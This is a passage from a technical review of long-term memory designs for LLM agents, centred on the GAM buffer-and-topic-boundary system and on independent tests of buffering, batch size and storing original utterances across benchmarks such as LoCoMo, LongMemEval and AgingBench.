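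### Errors that could outlive their deletion

Deleting a bad memory entry may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. An agent stores a mistaken rule, follows it in its next tasks, and keeps records of what it did. If it later draws lessons from those records, it can relearn the mistake even after someone deletes the original rule. Rules derived from the original also survive unless someone finds and deletes them.

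They break the risk into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the agent draws a new lesson from records made under a bad rule's influence, α the chance that such a lesson is bad, and η the chance that the agent then stores it. The chance of all three is q × α × η. If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.5, one round of learning in ten stores a bad lesson of this kind. Deleting the old rule doesn't directly change any of the three, but screening new lessons lowers η, and leaving out the affected records lowers q.

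The evidence that this loop operates is thin. In most of six settings, lessons with at least one harmful ancestor were more likely to be harmful themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But the researchers labelled a lesson harmful if tasks went worse when the agent retrieved it. An agent may retrieve some lessons mainly for hard tasks, so the label may partly reflect task difficulty. The researchers didn't run the most direct test, deleting a harmful lesson to see whether it returns.

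Their evidence on storing lessons is stronger. Agents wrote guidance for a task from their raw records, then either discarded it or saved it for later tasks. After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, the agents that discarded it did better in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 points. With Llama 4 Scout, for example, they completed 54.7% of unseen household chores, compared with 26.7% for agents that saved their guidance. This fits the puzzle experiments, in which agents did better with raw records than with rewritten lessons.

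These agents performed tasks rather than chatting, but a similar loop seems possible in conversation. Suppose the store wrongly says that the user already lives in Porto, and the agent recommends a dentist there. That reply enters the buffer of dialogue that the agent will later consolidate. Even if the user deletes the false entry before the merge, the recommendation stays in the buffer and implies that the user lives in Porto. Write isolation keeps the buffer from altering the store, but the store still influences the replies that go into the buffer. In HaluMem, memory systems often stored planted false remarks that the assistant had made about the user, which suggests that the risk is real.

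### When old facts become wrong

Append-only memory did fairly well in the puzzle experiments, where the rules never changed. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the rules change. In each run, an agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks. Partway through, without warning, the tool that had worked stopped working and a different one started to work.

| Memory | Success after the reversal (%) |
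|---|---|
| None | 30.9 |
| Append-only | 21.0 |
| Latest success replaces the old one | 21.0 |
| TEPA | 95.0 |

These are averages over 50 runs. The append-only agent did worse than an agent with no memory, because its old records kept pointing to the wrong tool. Replacing an old record with the latest success didn't help, since the agent rarely tried anything that could succeed.

TEPA counts how many results have supported each record (s) and how many have contradicted it (f). It estimates the record's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) and retires the record to an archive when this estimate drops below 0.3. A record with ten supporting results would need 25 contradicting ones to be retired this way, so a second rule retires it sooner if most of its recent results contradict it. Ordinary searches no longer return retired records, but the agent can still look them up.

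TEPA's scores are less impressive than they look because a fixed program, rather than a language model, made the choices and always had correct labels for which records concerned the same thing. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of those labels, TEPA's score fell to 77.7%. In a second test, where a user's preferences reversed, append-only memory scored 13.8%, no memory scored 83.7%, and a version of TEPA scored 87.2%. But over the whole test, that version did no better than no memory.

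A third test used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to answer questions about facts that had been replaced. TEPA and a simple rule that keeps only the latest value both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory. On a much longer version of the test, TEPA scored 0% and append-only memory 35%. Retiring old entries works when an agent can tell which entries have been replaced, but can otherwise do harm.

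In a conversation, a stale memory is less likely to be worse than no memory, because without one the agent can't guess personal facts. But AgingBench finds the same general problem, since the systems that keep every version of a changing fact often answer with an old one.

### Scripted users and real ones

All these conversations and tasks follow scripts, which probably makes some kinds of damage look worse than they would be in ordinary use. AgingBench gives each changing fact 24 versions over 50 sessions, so a user may switch coworking spaces every second conversation. For each fixed fact, there are 12 competing facts about other people. The simulated user states a fixed fact only once, while real people tend to repeat what matters to them. The MemDoctor results suggest that a second record of a fact removes most of the harm. Real users can also object when an agent gets something wrong.

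Other features make the tests too easy. AgingBench's agents answer questions at each checkpoint, but these answers are never added to the conversation, so a wrong answer can't lead to another bad memory. The questions are also unusually direct. When Zhu, Ro and colleagues replaced "Who is my current nutritionist?" with a request to draft an email to the nutritionist, accuracy fell across the systems they tested. Most of the failed drafts looked complete, and only a minority of failed replies asked the user for the missing name.

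The rates in AgingBench are therefore a poor guide to how fast a real assistant's memory would decay, and they could be too high or too low. The differences between designs should be more reliable, because every system received the same histories. An agent that keeps rewriting a summary will probably lose more information than one that keeps separate notes, whoever is talking to it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues have not yet compared their results with records from deployed agents.

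## The buffer-and-boundary design, and its authors' own tests

GAM (Graph-based Agentic Memory) combines write isolation, delayed consolidation and merging at topic boundaries. None of the systems in AgingBench combines all three. Wu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind LongMemEval, released GAM in April 2026. It needs no training, so a developer can build it around an existing language model.

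### Four parts of the store

GAM adds new dialogue to an event graph, which is the buffer. Each utterance becomes a node that contains the original words and links to what came just before. Wu and colleagues' largest reported graph has 3,307 links for 657 utterances and 84 topics, so each utterance probably links to several earlier ones. The buffer holds up to 2,048 tokens, a little under 50 turns of a typical LoCoMo conversation.

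The long-term store is a topic graph. Each node covers one stretch of conversation on a single subject, and links connect related subjects. GAM also archives the event graphs it has already merged and links each topic to the raw utterances behind it in the archive, so the agent can get from a topic back to what the user said.

To merge a stretch of dialogue, GAM first prompts a model for keywords and a summary of one or two sentences, in "the fewest words possible". It stores the summary and the full text of the utterances in a new topic node. It then finds the five existing topics whose embeddings are closest to the summary's. For each one, a model names its relation to the new topic (support, contradiction, shared entity, cause, similar meaning or none) and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is above a threshold, GAM links the two topics. Finally, it moves the event graph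 to the archive, connects it to the new topic and empties the buffer.

Comparing only five topics keeps the computation for this step from increasing as the graph grows. An implementation would need to discard pairs that the model labels unrelated, because the published procedure checks only the model's confidence in its label, which can be very high even when the label is "unrelated".

No step changes the text of an existing topic. A merge adds a node and some links, so the topic graph is effectively append-only.

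### Deciding when a topic has ended

Wu and colleagues start from a general problem, which is to choose when to update the store so that the total cost over a conversation is as low as possible. They write it as

π* = arg min E[ Σ (C_enc + C_inter) ]

Here π is the update policy, C_enc is the cost of recording a turn, and C_inter is the expected cost of interference between new dialogue and the long-term store. The sum runs over all turns. The researchers also want retrieval to stay accurate, but the formula has no term for this, so an agent that never merged anything would apparently score well.

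Nobody can calculate future interference in the middle of a conversation, so they replace the problem with a yes-or-no indicator:

b = 1 if Δ(G_event, G_topic) > ε, and b = 0 otherwise

Δ is the distance in meaning between the event graph and the topic graph, and ε is a threshold. GAM merges the buffer when b is 1.

The working system doesn't calculate this distance either. It gives the buffered text to a language model, which lists the points where the conversation moves to "a completely different subject or theme". A list of 2 and 6 means the topic changes after utterances 2 and 6.

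The formula and the model can give different results, because the formula compares the buffer with the long-term store, while the model compares one part of the buffer with the next. Suppose a user who has never mentioned moving house spends a whole session on it. The buffer is very unlike the store, so the formula would trigger a merge. But the subject never changes, so the model should find no boundary. GAM uses the model's result, so its tests provide evidence about the prompt but little about the formula.

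GAM runs this check only when a session ends, the conversation pauses or the buffer overflows. If a topic is too long for the buffer, GAM may split it and rely on a strong link to reconnect the halves. On LoCoMo, overflow should be rare, because an average session has about 950 tokens, less than half the buffer's capacity. GAM therefore mostly waits until a session ends, then divides it by topic. In one test, it divided 27 sessions into 84 topics, with about three topics per session and eight utterances per topic.

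### Lisbon, noodles and Porto

Suppose the user mentions Lisbon, the instant noodles and then Porto, and later asks for help with a tax form. During the session, each remark becomes a node in the event graph, and the topic graph doesn't change. When the session ends, the model reads the conversation and should put a boundary where the tax form comes up. GAM then creates one topic for the move and another for the tax form.

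The first summary might read "User plans to move to Porto in spring, after considering Lisbon". The model summarizes both remarks together, so it can record the right destination, and no topic ever gives Lisbon as the destination. The noodles probably don't appear in such a short summary, but if the model treats them as a separate subject, they get their own topic. GAM has no step that judges whether a subject is worth remembering, so the buffer holds passing remarks back for a while but doesn't filter them out.

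Now suppose the user mentions Porto only after starting the tax form. Both remarks are still in the buffer when the session ends, but they fall on different sides of the boundary, and GAM summarises each side separately. The summary of the move gives Lisbon as the destination, and the summary of the tax form may not mention Porto. Keeping both remarks in the buffer helps only if the model is given them together when it writes the summary.

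If the change comes a week later, GAM creates a new topic about Porto. The old topic is probably among the five closest, and the model can label the pair a contradiction. Both topics stay in the store with their original wording, because GAM has no step that retires an outdated fact.

### Finding a memory again

GAM retrieves from the top down. It finds the topics whose embeddings are closest to the question, adds the topics linked to them, and collects all the archived utterances under these topics. It follows every kind of link, so a contradiction link brings in the old topic just as a similarity link would.

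A cross-encoder then ranks the utterances. This is a model that reads the question and an utterance together and estimates how relevant the utterance is, which is usually more precise than comparing two embeddings. GAM multiplies the estimate P by up to three bonuses:

score = P × 1.4^time × 1.4^role × 1.2^confidence

Each exponent is 1 if its condition applies and 0 otherwise. An utterance earns the time bonus if it contains a time expression that fits a question about time, the role bonus if the person the question concerns said it, and the confidence bonus if it passed a consistency check when GAM recorded it. An utterance with a relevance of 0.5 that earns the time and role bonuses scores 0.98, so it outranks one with a relevance of 0.9 and no bonuses.

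GAM uses the summaries to help decide where to search, but the agent answers from the highest-scoring utterances, which are in the user's own words. A distorted summary can therefore send the search to the wrong topic, but it is less likely than a distorted entry in Mem0 to become a premise of the answer.

The formula doesn't favour recent remarks. Suppose the user says in January that they'll probably move to Lisbon in the spring, and a week later says it will be Porto instead. If they then ask where to look for a flat this spring, the Lisbon remark can get the time bonus because it mentions spring, while the Porto remark gets none. The model may still answer correctly if it receives both remarks with their dates.

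### What happens to a question about the buffer

The retrieval equations cover only archived utterances, not those still in the buffer. This matters little during a session because the current conversation is normally in the model's context window.

The agent can lose access to remarks if a session ends without a boundary. In the published procedure, GAM merges the buffer only if the model finds a change of topic, and a short session entirely about the move has none. Wu and colleagues specify only that GAM then resets or trims the buffer "according to the consolidation result". If GAM clears the buffer, the remarks are lost. If they stay in the buffer, the agent still can't find them when the next session starts, because they are in neither the context window nor the archive.

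A developer could avoid both outcomes by treating the end of every session as a boundary and searching the buffer along with the archive. LoCoMo is a poor test for this problem because its questions come after the whole conversation ends.

### Scores on LoCoMo

Wu and colleagues compared GAM with several other systems on LoCoMo, leaving out the adversarial questions. The table gives average F1 for GAM and the three strongest competitors in the main comparison. One competitor, A-Mem, keeps a network of notes and can revise old notes when new ones arrive.

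| Backbone | GAM | Mem0 | MemoryOS | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.27 | 30.11 | 20.03 | 21.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.00 | 35.38 | 28.86 | 24.20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.38 | 37.29 | 24.11 | 27.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.14 | 40.37 | 36.27 | 32.41 |

GAM has the highest average with every backbone, but its lead over Mem0 shrinks from 6.2 points with Llama to 2.8 with GPT-4o-mini. These averages weight the four question types equally, although some types have many more questions than others.

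On temporal questions with GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 scored 56.42 and GAM 51.96. Wu and colleagues suggest that GAM may compress chronological details that Mem0 retrieves from raw traces. This explanation is strange, because Mem0 extracts facts while GAM keeps the original words. Mem0 may instead benefit from working out dates when it writes memories, as it did in Kwon's test when it turned "last Friday" into a calendar date. An agent that retrieves "last Friday" from an archive has to work out the date when it answers.

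All four backbones are now far behind current models, and beating Mem0 is no longer good evidence that a memory system is useful on LoCoMo. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) tested Mem0 on one LoCoMo conversation with 152 questions. With GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 answered 78% correctly, compared with 74% when the model read the whole conversation. With GPT-6 Luna, Mem0 scored 80% and reading everything scored 92%. With Claude Opus 5.5, both scored 95%. Peng ran each combination once, so small differences may be due to chance, but for conversations this short, a current model gains little or nothing from Mem0.

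The comparison on LoCoMo also lacks two simple baselines: giving the model the whole conversation, and searching the raw utterances without a topic graph. The missing search baseline matters more because GAM also answers from raw utterances. In Peng's test, a plain keyword search of the conversation scored 74% with GPT-4o-mini, only four points below Mem0. Wu and colleagues did compare GAM with the first baseline, direct input, on another benchmark, which uses written descriptions of films. With Qwen2.5 7B, GAM answered 55.5% of the questions correctly and direct input 47.4%. So GAM can help a small model with a long text, but the result may not hold for models that handle long texts well.

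GAM used few tokens and little time to answer queries. With Qwen2.5 7B, it used 1,370 tokens and took 0.80 seconds per question, while Mem0 used 1,534 tokens and took 0.51 seconds. A-Mem used 4,221 tokens, and MemoryOS took 154 seconds. These figures exclude the tokens and time used to write memories. Wu and colleagues separately measured the boundary check, which used 932 input tokens and took 0.63 seconds per session, but they did not measure the summaries or links. With 84 topics, each needing one summary and up to five comparisons, the model could make about 500 further calls over 27 sessions.

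### Scores on television scripts

The other main benchmark, LongDialQA, tests whether an agent can follow conversations among many people. It has since been revised and renamed GroupChat-Bench, so some details may differ from the version used to test GAM. *GroupChat-Bench* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the dialogue from five seasons each of the television comedies *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. It keeps the scenes that include a particular main character, such as Ross in *Friends*, and treats each scene as a session. Each show has between 788 and 2,347 sessions and about 350,000 tokens.

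Half the test questions come from fan quizzes. The others come from a dated record of facts about the characters, and might ask who someone's boyfriend was on a particular day. A fifth of the questions have no answer in the scenes the agent has processed so far, so the right reply is "I don't know".

Language models have already learned a lot about these shows, so Kim and colleagues give the characters new names. In a harder version, they swap the names among the characters, which makes a model's existing knowledge misleading. Renaming works only partly, since models given none of the dialogue still answered between 21% and 32% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

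GAM's scores on this benchmark are very low, as are those of the other systems.

| Backbone | GAM (F1) | Mem0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.36 | 6.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.55 | 10.27 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.86 | 11.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.18 | 10.90 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise GAM's 86% lead over MemoryOS with Qwen2.5 7B, which is a gap of less than six points (12.55 against 6.76). GAM's lead over Mem0 is less than half a point with the two strongest backbones. GAM also scored lower with GPT-4o-mini than with the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, which suggests these scores depend heavily on how a model words its answers.

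Kim and colleagues report much higher scores on the revised benchmark with three open models, the newest from 2026. Mem0 chose the right answer 62% to 74% of the time, depending on the show and model. Multiple-choice accuracy isn't comparable with F1, but a good memory system can evidently do much better on this material than the GAM tests suggest. When most answers are wrong, a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one system remembers better than another.

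### Removing one part at a time

Wu and colleagues also removed each main part of GAM in turn and tested the rest on LoCoMo with Qwen2.5 7B.

| Version | Average F1 | Temporal questions | Single-fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 40.00 | 48.97 | 54.58 |
| Without the ranking step | 35.94 | 46.12 | 47.61 |
| Without the topic graph | 35.07 | 39.74 | 52.46 |
| Without switching between buffering and merging | 32.58 | 39.53 | 43.72 |
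| Without the event graph | 25.06 | 33.61 | 26.68 |

Removing the event graph lowered scores the most, by 28 points on single-fact questions and 15 on temporal ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that narrative structure is essential for getting the order of events right, but the larger single-fact drop suggests that the original utterances may matter more than the graph that connects them. Without the event graph, GAM probably also loses the archived utterances it answers from, and a two-sentence summary often won't contain the detail needed to answer a single-fact question. The ranking formula also scores each utterance separately, without using the links between them.

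Kim and colleagues found something similar with their own memory system, which keeps raw sessions alongside a graph of extracted facts. On the *Friends* questions, removing the raw sessions lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 points across three models, while removing the graph lowered it by 4.6.

The ranking step also accounts for much of GAM's advantage over Mem0. Without it, GAM scores 35.94, barely above Mem0's 35.38. This step does not depend on when the agent writes its memories, so a developer could add it to a system with no buffer.

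Removing state switching tests the buffer most directly, and it lowered average F1 by 7.4 points. This version presumably adds new dialogue to the topic graph as it arrives. Wu and colleagues take the drop as evidence that separating recording from merging prevents contamination, but it could also arise because a system that writes immediately stores smaller pieces of dialogue. An utterance such as "Actually, it'll be Porto" makes a poor topic by itself because it doesn't mention a move, so search may miss it even though the entry is accurate.

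### Do the boundaries need to be right?

Wu and colleagues compared topic boundaries with other ways of dividing the conversations. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average F1 was 40.00 for topic boundaries, 36.59 for whole sessions, and 34.23 for 256-token windows. On temporal questions, topic boundaries scored 48.97 and the best alternative 44.12.

The size of the pieces doesn't easily explain this. A 256-token window holds about six turns, close to the average topic length of eight, and a whole session has about 24. Smaller batches of three and five turns did no worse than the 256-token windows. The windows may have done badly because they can cut an utterance in half.

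Wu and colleagues then damaged the boundaries on purpose. At the highest noise level, they deleted about 40% of the boundaries or moved them by at most two turns, and added random new ones equal to about 40% of the original number. Average F1 fell only to 38.60, still above the scores for sessions and fixed windows.

GAM clearly tolerates slightly misplaced boundaries, which is useful because people often return to a subject or change it gradually, and two readers might disagree about where a topic ends. On temporal questions, moderate noise even raised F1, from 48.97 to a peak of 51.72. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra cuts produced smaller memories, which made it easier to find when something happened. If so, topic boundaries aren't the best places to cut for some questions.

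The test is less informative about whether GAM needs topic boundaries at all, because about 60% of the original boundaries stayed in place and many of the others moved only slightly. The 1.4-point loss is small, but it is 41% of GAM's lead over whole sessions. A better comparison would use entirely random cuts, with pieces of the same average size as the topics. If that version scored close to 40, the topic boundaries would be unnecessary.

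It is also hard to tell how much of a 1.4-point difference is due to chance. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) published with the paper, Wu, Zhang and colleagues answer a question about error bars by citing average scores and graphs of how results vary with the settings. They also confirm that the evaluation was entirely automatic.

### From better answers to a cleaner store

Wu and colleagues designed GAM to reduce memory contamination and the mixing of separate subjects that they say results from it. They say contamination also causes memory loss, in which an old memory is still stored but has too few links to other memories for the agent to find it.

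None of their experiments measures either effect. Nobody checked GAM's summaries against the conversations, counted topics that mix two subjects, or looked for isolated topics. F1 scores only the answers, and an answer that names the wrong city can still score well. The experiments also omit the adversarial questions, which are the most likely to show that an agent treats something nobody said as fact.

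GAM's higher F1 doesn't show that its store is cleaner, because the buffer isn't the only important difference between GAM and the other systems. GAM also keeps the original words, which protects its answers whether or not it delays consolidation. If a model writes "User has decided to move to Lisbon" when the user said "probably", GAM can still retrieve the original remark and answer correctly. Its F1 doesn't suffer, although the summary is as contaminated as it would be in Mem0. Peng found a related advantage of keeping the source. When GPT-4o-mini wrote Mem0's store, Claude Opus 5.5 could answer only 84% of the questions from it, compared with 95% when Opus had written the store itself. A stronger model can't recover details that a weaker one left out of the notes, but it could find them in GAM's archive.

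GAM also never rewrites an old summary, so a new remark can't change "likely to move" into "lives in" in an existing topic, even if GAM writes the remark to the topic graph at once. The append-only design prevents this kind of drift by itself, and in the puzzle experiments, forbidding edits helped even without delaying writes. The 7.4 points GAM lost without state switching are therefore unlikely to come from damage to old summaries, unless that version also changed the rules for writing.

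Waiting could still reduce contamination at the first write, because a summary of a finished discussion can take account of a correction or make clear what "it" refers to, which Mem0's entry about the budgeting app in AgingBench failed to do. Showing this would require comparing two versions of GAM that differ only in when they write, and checking their summaries against the conversations. Both versions would keep the raw record, rank utterances in the same way and leave old summaries alone. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives reason for caution, calling delayed flushing a "deceptive trade-off" between how much a memory covers and how many questions it can answer.

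### As the graph grows

Wu and colleagues ran one test of how GAM performs with a longer history. They added sessions gradually and measured the graph, the resources used to answer each question, and the average F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Sessions | Utterances | Topics | Tokens per question | Seconds per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 8 | 1,604 | 3.49 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 363 | 43 | 1,864 | 4.16 | 0.57 |
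| 27 | 657 | 84 | 1,836 | 4.71 | 0.48 |

They present this as evidence that resource use stays under control, and token use did level off while the graph grew eightfold. But each question took several times longer than the 0.80 seconds in their main efficiency test. They also don't discuss the drop in F1, which fell by about a quarter over 27 sessions.

GAM doesn't rewrite old summaries, so drift in them can't explain the fall. Interference from similar utterances is a more likely cause, as with AgingBench's Naive RAG, which also kept every exchange unedited. The questions may also have become harder as the history grew. The test included no other systems, so it doesn't show whether GAM declines faster or slower than they do.

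Outdated facts should make this problem worse in a real deployment. A user who changes jobs four times will have at least four topics about work, all with equal standing in the ranking. LoCoMo hardly tests this, but AgingBench found the problem in other systems that keep every version of a fact.

Wu and colleagues note that people could correct a graph like GAM's by deleting a wrong topic or link, without retraining the model. They add that a privacy filter or a user's own rules about what to keep would fit naturally just before a merge. GAM includes neither a filter nor an interface for corrections. Anyone deleting a topic would also have to delete its archived utterances, because the agent uses those to answer. Deleting only the summary "User plans to move to Lisbon" would leave the original remark in the archive, where another topic's links might still lead to it.

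## Independent tests of waiting, batch size and topic boundaries

Wu and colleagues' tests do not show whether GAM benefits from waiting, from writing larger pieces at a time, or from keeping the user's words. Other researchers have varied some of these separately, though in different systems.

### A bigger buffer in MemoryOS

Zhou and colleagues, who were not part of the TEPA group, compared 12 memory systems and then changed individual parts of several of them. In MemoryOS, a short-term buffer holds recent dialogue until the system writes it to the main store. They enlarged this buffer in one version so that MemoryOS waited longer before each write. In another version, they kept the default buffer but required new dialogue to be more similar to an existing topic before it was merged into that topic.

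| Version of MemoryOS | LoCoMo F1 | Answers containing the exact reference answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.2 | 22.4 |
| Larger buffer | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Stricter merging | 23.5 | 22.8 |

Stricter merging gained only 0.3 F1 points. If the test used LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions, five answers changing from completely wrong to completely right would produce that gain. Zhou and colleagues recommend cautious merging as the best default, but they report no repeated runs or error bars, so the gain may be due to chance. The 2.6-point loss from the larger buffer is equivalent to about 40 such changes, so it is more likely to be real, although it comes from a single system.

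Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to delayed writing, which leaves recent evidence fragmented when a question arrives. LoCoMo's questions come after the conversation ends, so anything still in the buffer may never reach the main store. This would explain the whole loss if the larger buffer held an extra 11% of the conversation, or about 67 turns out of 600. That estimate assumes that the agent couldn't search the buffer, that the evidence was spread evenly over the conversation, and that every question about the buffered part scored zero. The paper doesn't give the buffer sizes or report whether the failed questions were about the last few sessions, so this remains a guess.

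### Original words, topics and distance

Zhou and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed what a system stores. They tested three versions of the system from *LightMem* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). One stored the user's exact words, another removed filler but kept the phrasing, and the third stored a summary of each session.

| What LightMem stored | LoCoMo F1 | LongMemEval answers containing the exact reference answer (%) |
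|---|---|---|
| User's exact words | 38.9 | 26.0 |
| User's words without filler | 38.6 | 10.7 |
| Session summaries | 15.6 | 11.7 |

On LoCoMo, replacing the user's words with summaries lowered the score by 23.3 points, about nine times the loss from the larger buffer in MemoryOS. Removing filler made almost no difference on LoCoMo, but on LongMemEval it more than halved the share of answers with the exact wording. A word that looks like filler when the agent stores it may later be needed in an answer.

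Topic boundaries mattered much less. MemoChat divides a conversation into topics and writes a memo on each. It scored 33.5 F1 on LoCoMo when a simple rule chose the topics and 34.4 when a language model did. On LongMemEval, the simple rule did better: 10.7% of answers contained the exact reference answer, compared with 7.3% with the language model. In a separate test, forcing MemoChat to treat each window of dialogue as a single topic lowered its F1 only from 16.6 to 16.2.

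MemoChat's default version scored 34.4 in one test and 16.6 in another on the same benchmark, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference. Mem0 scored about 6 on LoCoMo in their tests but between 30 and 40 in Wu and colleagues' tests of GAM. MemOS scored 40.8 with its fast method of extracting memories and 5.0 with its more detailed one, although the detailed method did slightly better on LongMemEval. A drop that large on only one benchmark could come from a fault in the setup. Scores are safer to compare within one of these tests than between them. Two of the researchers also work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, but the tests of buffering and topic boundaries didn't involve MemOS.

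An agent that keeps the original words must also be able to find them. Zhou and colleagues grouped LoCoMo questions by the number of sessions between the earliest supporting remark and the end of the conversation. As this gap grew from 1–5 sessions to 26–31, the F1 of a plain embedding search fell from 37.1 to 7.4. Cognee, MemOS and MemoryOS, which organise memories by topic or by the relations between them, scored substantially higher on questions with distant evidence.

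They also measured how often the annotated evidence appeared in a system's search results. SimpleMem was best when only the top result counted, at 39.0%. With ten results, A-Mem had the evidence for 85.9% of questions and MemTree for 80.5%. A-Mem links related notes, and MemTree arranges its entries in a hierarchy. These results favour GAM's combination of original utterances and a topic graph, although neither feature depends on waiting. The results also suggest that an unsearchable buffer hurts retrieval, because it hides the recent remarks that a plain search would find most easily.

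### Joining sessions together

Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, tested the effect of making a system write from more dialogue at once. For 60 LongMemEval questions, they joined neighbouring sessions in groups of two, four or eight, without changing the dialogue, questions or answers. The average session grew from about 2,300 tokens to 20,000. They then ran Mem0 and another memory system, MemU, with each writing from one session at a time.

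Both systems stored fewer entries as the sessions grew. In one history, the user mentions a three-day camping trip to Big Sur and a five-day trip to Yellowstone, and the question is how many days the two trips lasted in total.

| Sessions joined | Average tokens per session, all 60 histories | Mem0 entries | Words in Mem0's store | Trips still recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,311 | 162 | 13,536 | Both |
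| 2 | 4,677 | 97 | 7,975 | Both |
| 4 | 9,577 | 59 | 5,584 | Big Sur only |
| 8 | 20,085 | 28 | 2,202 | Big Sur only |

If this history had the average number of sessions, Mem0 went from about three entries per write to about five when each write covered almost nine times as much text. Entries averaged about 80 words in both cases. Mem0 seems to produce a handful of notes however much text it receives, so a larger batch leaves more out.

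Accuracy also fell, but not steadily. In another history, the user mentions buying a barbecue smoker. Mem0 recorded the purchase from the original sessions and when Cai and colleagues joined sessions in groups of four, but missed it with groups of two and eight. MemU recorded it only with groups of four and eight. Whether a system recorded a fact therefore depended partly on the text around it.

This test measures the harm from large batches, but it doesn't separate the effect of batch size from the effect of mixing topics. Neighbouring sessions in LongMemEval are usually unrelated, so the larger batches also covered more subjects. The batches were much larger than GAM's, too. Even one original session is longer than GAM's 2,048-token buffer, and GAM usually summarises only about eight utterances at a time. The results suggest that saving up a week of chats for one merge is risky, but they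 provide little evidence about waiting until the end of a short discussion.

Larger batches helped in the puzzle experiments, partly because the model could compare related puzzles. The two camping trips are separate facts, so the model gains little from seeing them together and only has to include both.

Cai and colleagues' own alternative, Threader, stores the original dialogue in topic segments and uses no language model to write memories. With GPT-5-mini answering, Threader got 90.6% of LongMemEval questions right, compared with 84.8% for the best competitor and 57.2% for Mem0. But keeping only the original words works less well when the agent has to infer a general preference. With the smaller GPT-5-nano, Threader answered 63.3% of the 30 preference questions correctly, while MemOS answered all of them correctly.

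They also compared topic segments with fixed chunks of the same dialogue. When the agent retrieved five pieces, it answered 82.6% of questions correctly with topic segments and 82.4% with 500-token chunks, a difference of one question in 500. With twelve pieces, the scores were 90.6% and 85.6%. Some of this larger gap may be because twelve topic segments contain more text than twelve short chunks. Chunks of 1,000 tokens did about as well as the shorter ones, at 86.4%, but 2,000-token chunks scored 79.8%.

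Threader's boundaries are far from exact. Its segmenter had an F1 score, which combines the share of its boundaries that were right with the share of reference boundaries it found, of 0.48, or 0.59 when a boundary could be one turn off. Wu and colleagues also found that GAM tolerates misplaced boundaries.

### LightMem with buffers of different sizes

Fang and colleagues came closest to changing batch size alone. In LightMem, a small model deletes the words it rates least informative, and the system splits the rest into segments by topic. The segments collect in a buffer, and when the buffer reaches a set size, a language model summarises each segment. Fang and colleagues varied that size from 0 to 1,024 tokens and tested the system on LongMemEval. The table averages their results over several settings for the share of words kept, five for GPT-4o-mini and three for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

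| Buffer size (tokens) | Accuracy with GPT-4o-mini (%) | Accuracy with Qwen3-30B-A3B (%) | Model calls per history, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 46 |
| 256 | 64.4 | 60.8 | 30 |
| 512 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 7 |

Larger buffers consistently reduced model calls but didn't always improve accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was about the same up to 512 tokens and fell at 1,024. Qwen's best average, 66.7%, came at 768 tokens, but its results rose and fell without a clear pattern. With 500 questions, chance alone could shift a single result by about two points. One of Qwen's results appears as 70.20% in one table and 73.20% in another.

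The drop for GPT-4o-mini depended on how much text LightMem had already deleted. When LightMem kept 60% of the words or fewer, going from no buffer to a 1,024-token buffer lowered the model's score by 10 to 13 points. When it kept 70% or 80%, the same change raised the score by two or three points. A large batch may therefore be harmful mainly when deletions have already made the text hard to follow.

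Even with a buffer size of zero, each call covered about five exchanges on average, since there were 46 calls for a LongMemEval history of about 48 sessions and 240 exchanges. With a 1,024-token buffer, each call covered about 33. The test therefore compares small batches with large ones, and can't show whether small batches are better than writing after each exchange.

Topic boundaries helped more than a larger buffer. When Fang and colleagues removed the step in LightMem that divides the dialogue into topics, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with GPT-4o-mini and 5.4 with Qwen. LightMem's boundaries were over 80% accurate in a separate test, but that test treated the breaks between LongMemEval's sessions as the correct boundaries. Those sessions are mostly unrelated, so the breaks between them are easier to find than a gradual change of subject.

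LightMem has a second, longer delay. During a conversation, it only adds entries. Later, while the agent is idle, a language model goes through the store and uses newer entries to update older ones. This is delayed consolidation with editing, and Fang and colleagues tested the same stores before and after it. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points in two of six configurations and fell by between 1.4 and 5.1 points in the other four. Across all six, it fell by an average of 1.6 points.

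Fang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the idle-time update makes memory more reliable. In their example, a user plans a trip to Tokyo and two hours later asks about trains to Kyoto. A system that updates immediately might overwrite the first entry with "User plans Kyoto trip", whereas LightMem keeps both. But it does so because it adds entries without editing old ones. The later update can still lose the Tokyo entry if the model wrongly treats the two remarks as contradictory.

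### Other ways to decide when to write

*LycheeMemory V2* watches for a change of subject during the conversation instead of checking for one afterwards, as GAM usually does. It compares the embedding of each new exchange with the average of the current segment and with the exchange just before it:

surprise = 1 − max(similarity to the segment, similarity to the last exchange)

If a new exchange has a similarity of 0.3 to the segment and 0.6 to the last exchange, its surprise is 0.4, or one minus the larger similarity. Using the larger similarity lets a conversation change gradually without triggering a write. The system combines surprise with the number of tokens and turns in the segment and how much the new exchange would weaken the segment's unity. If the combined score is high enough, the system closes the segment and a language model writes entries from it.

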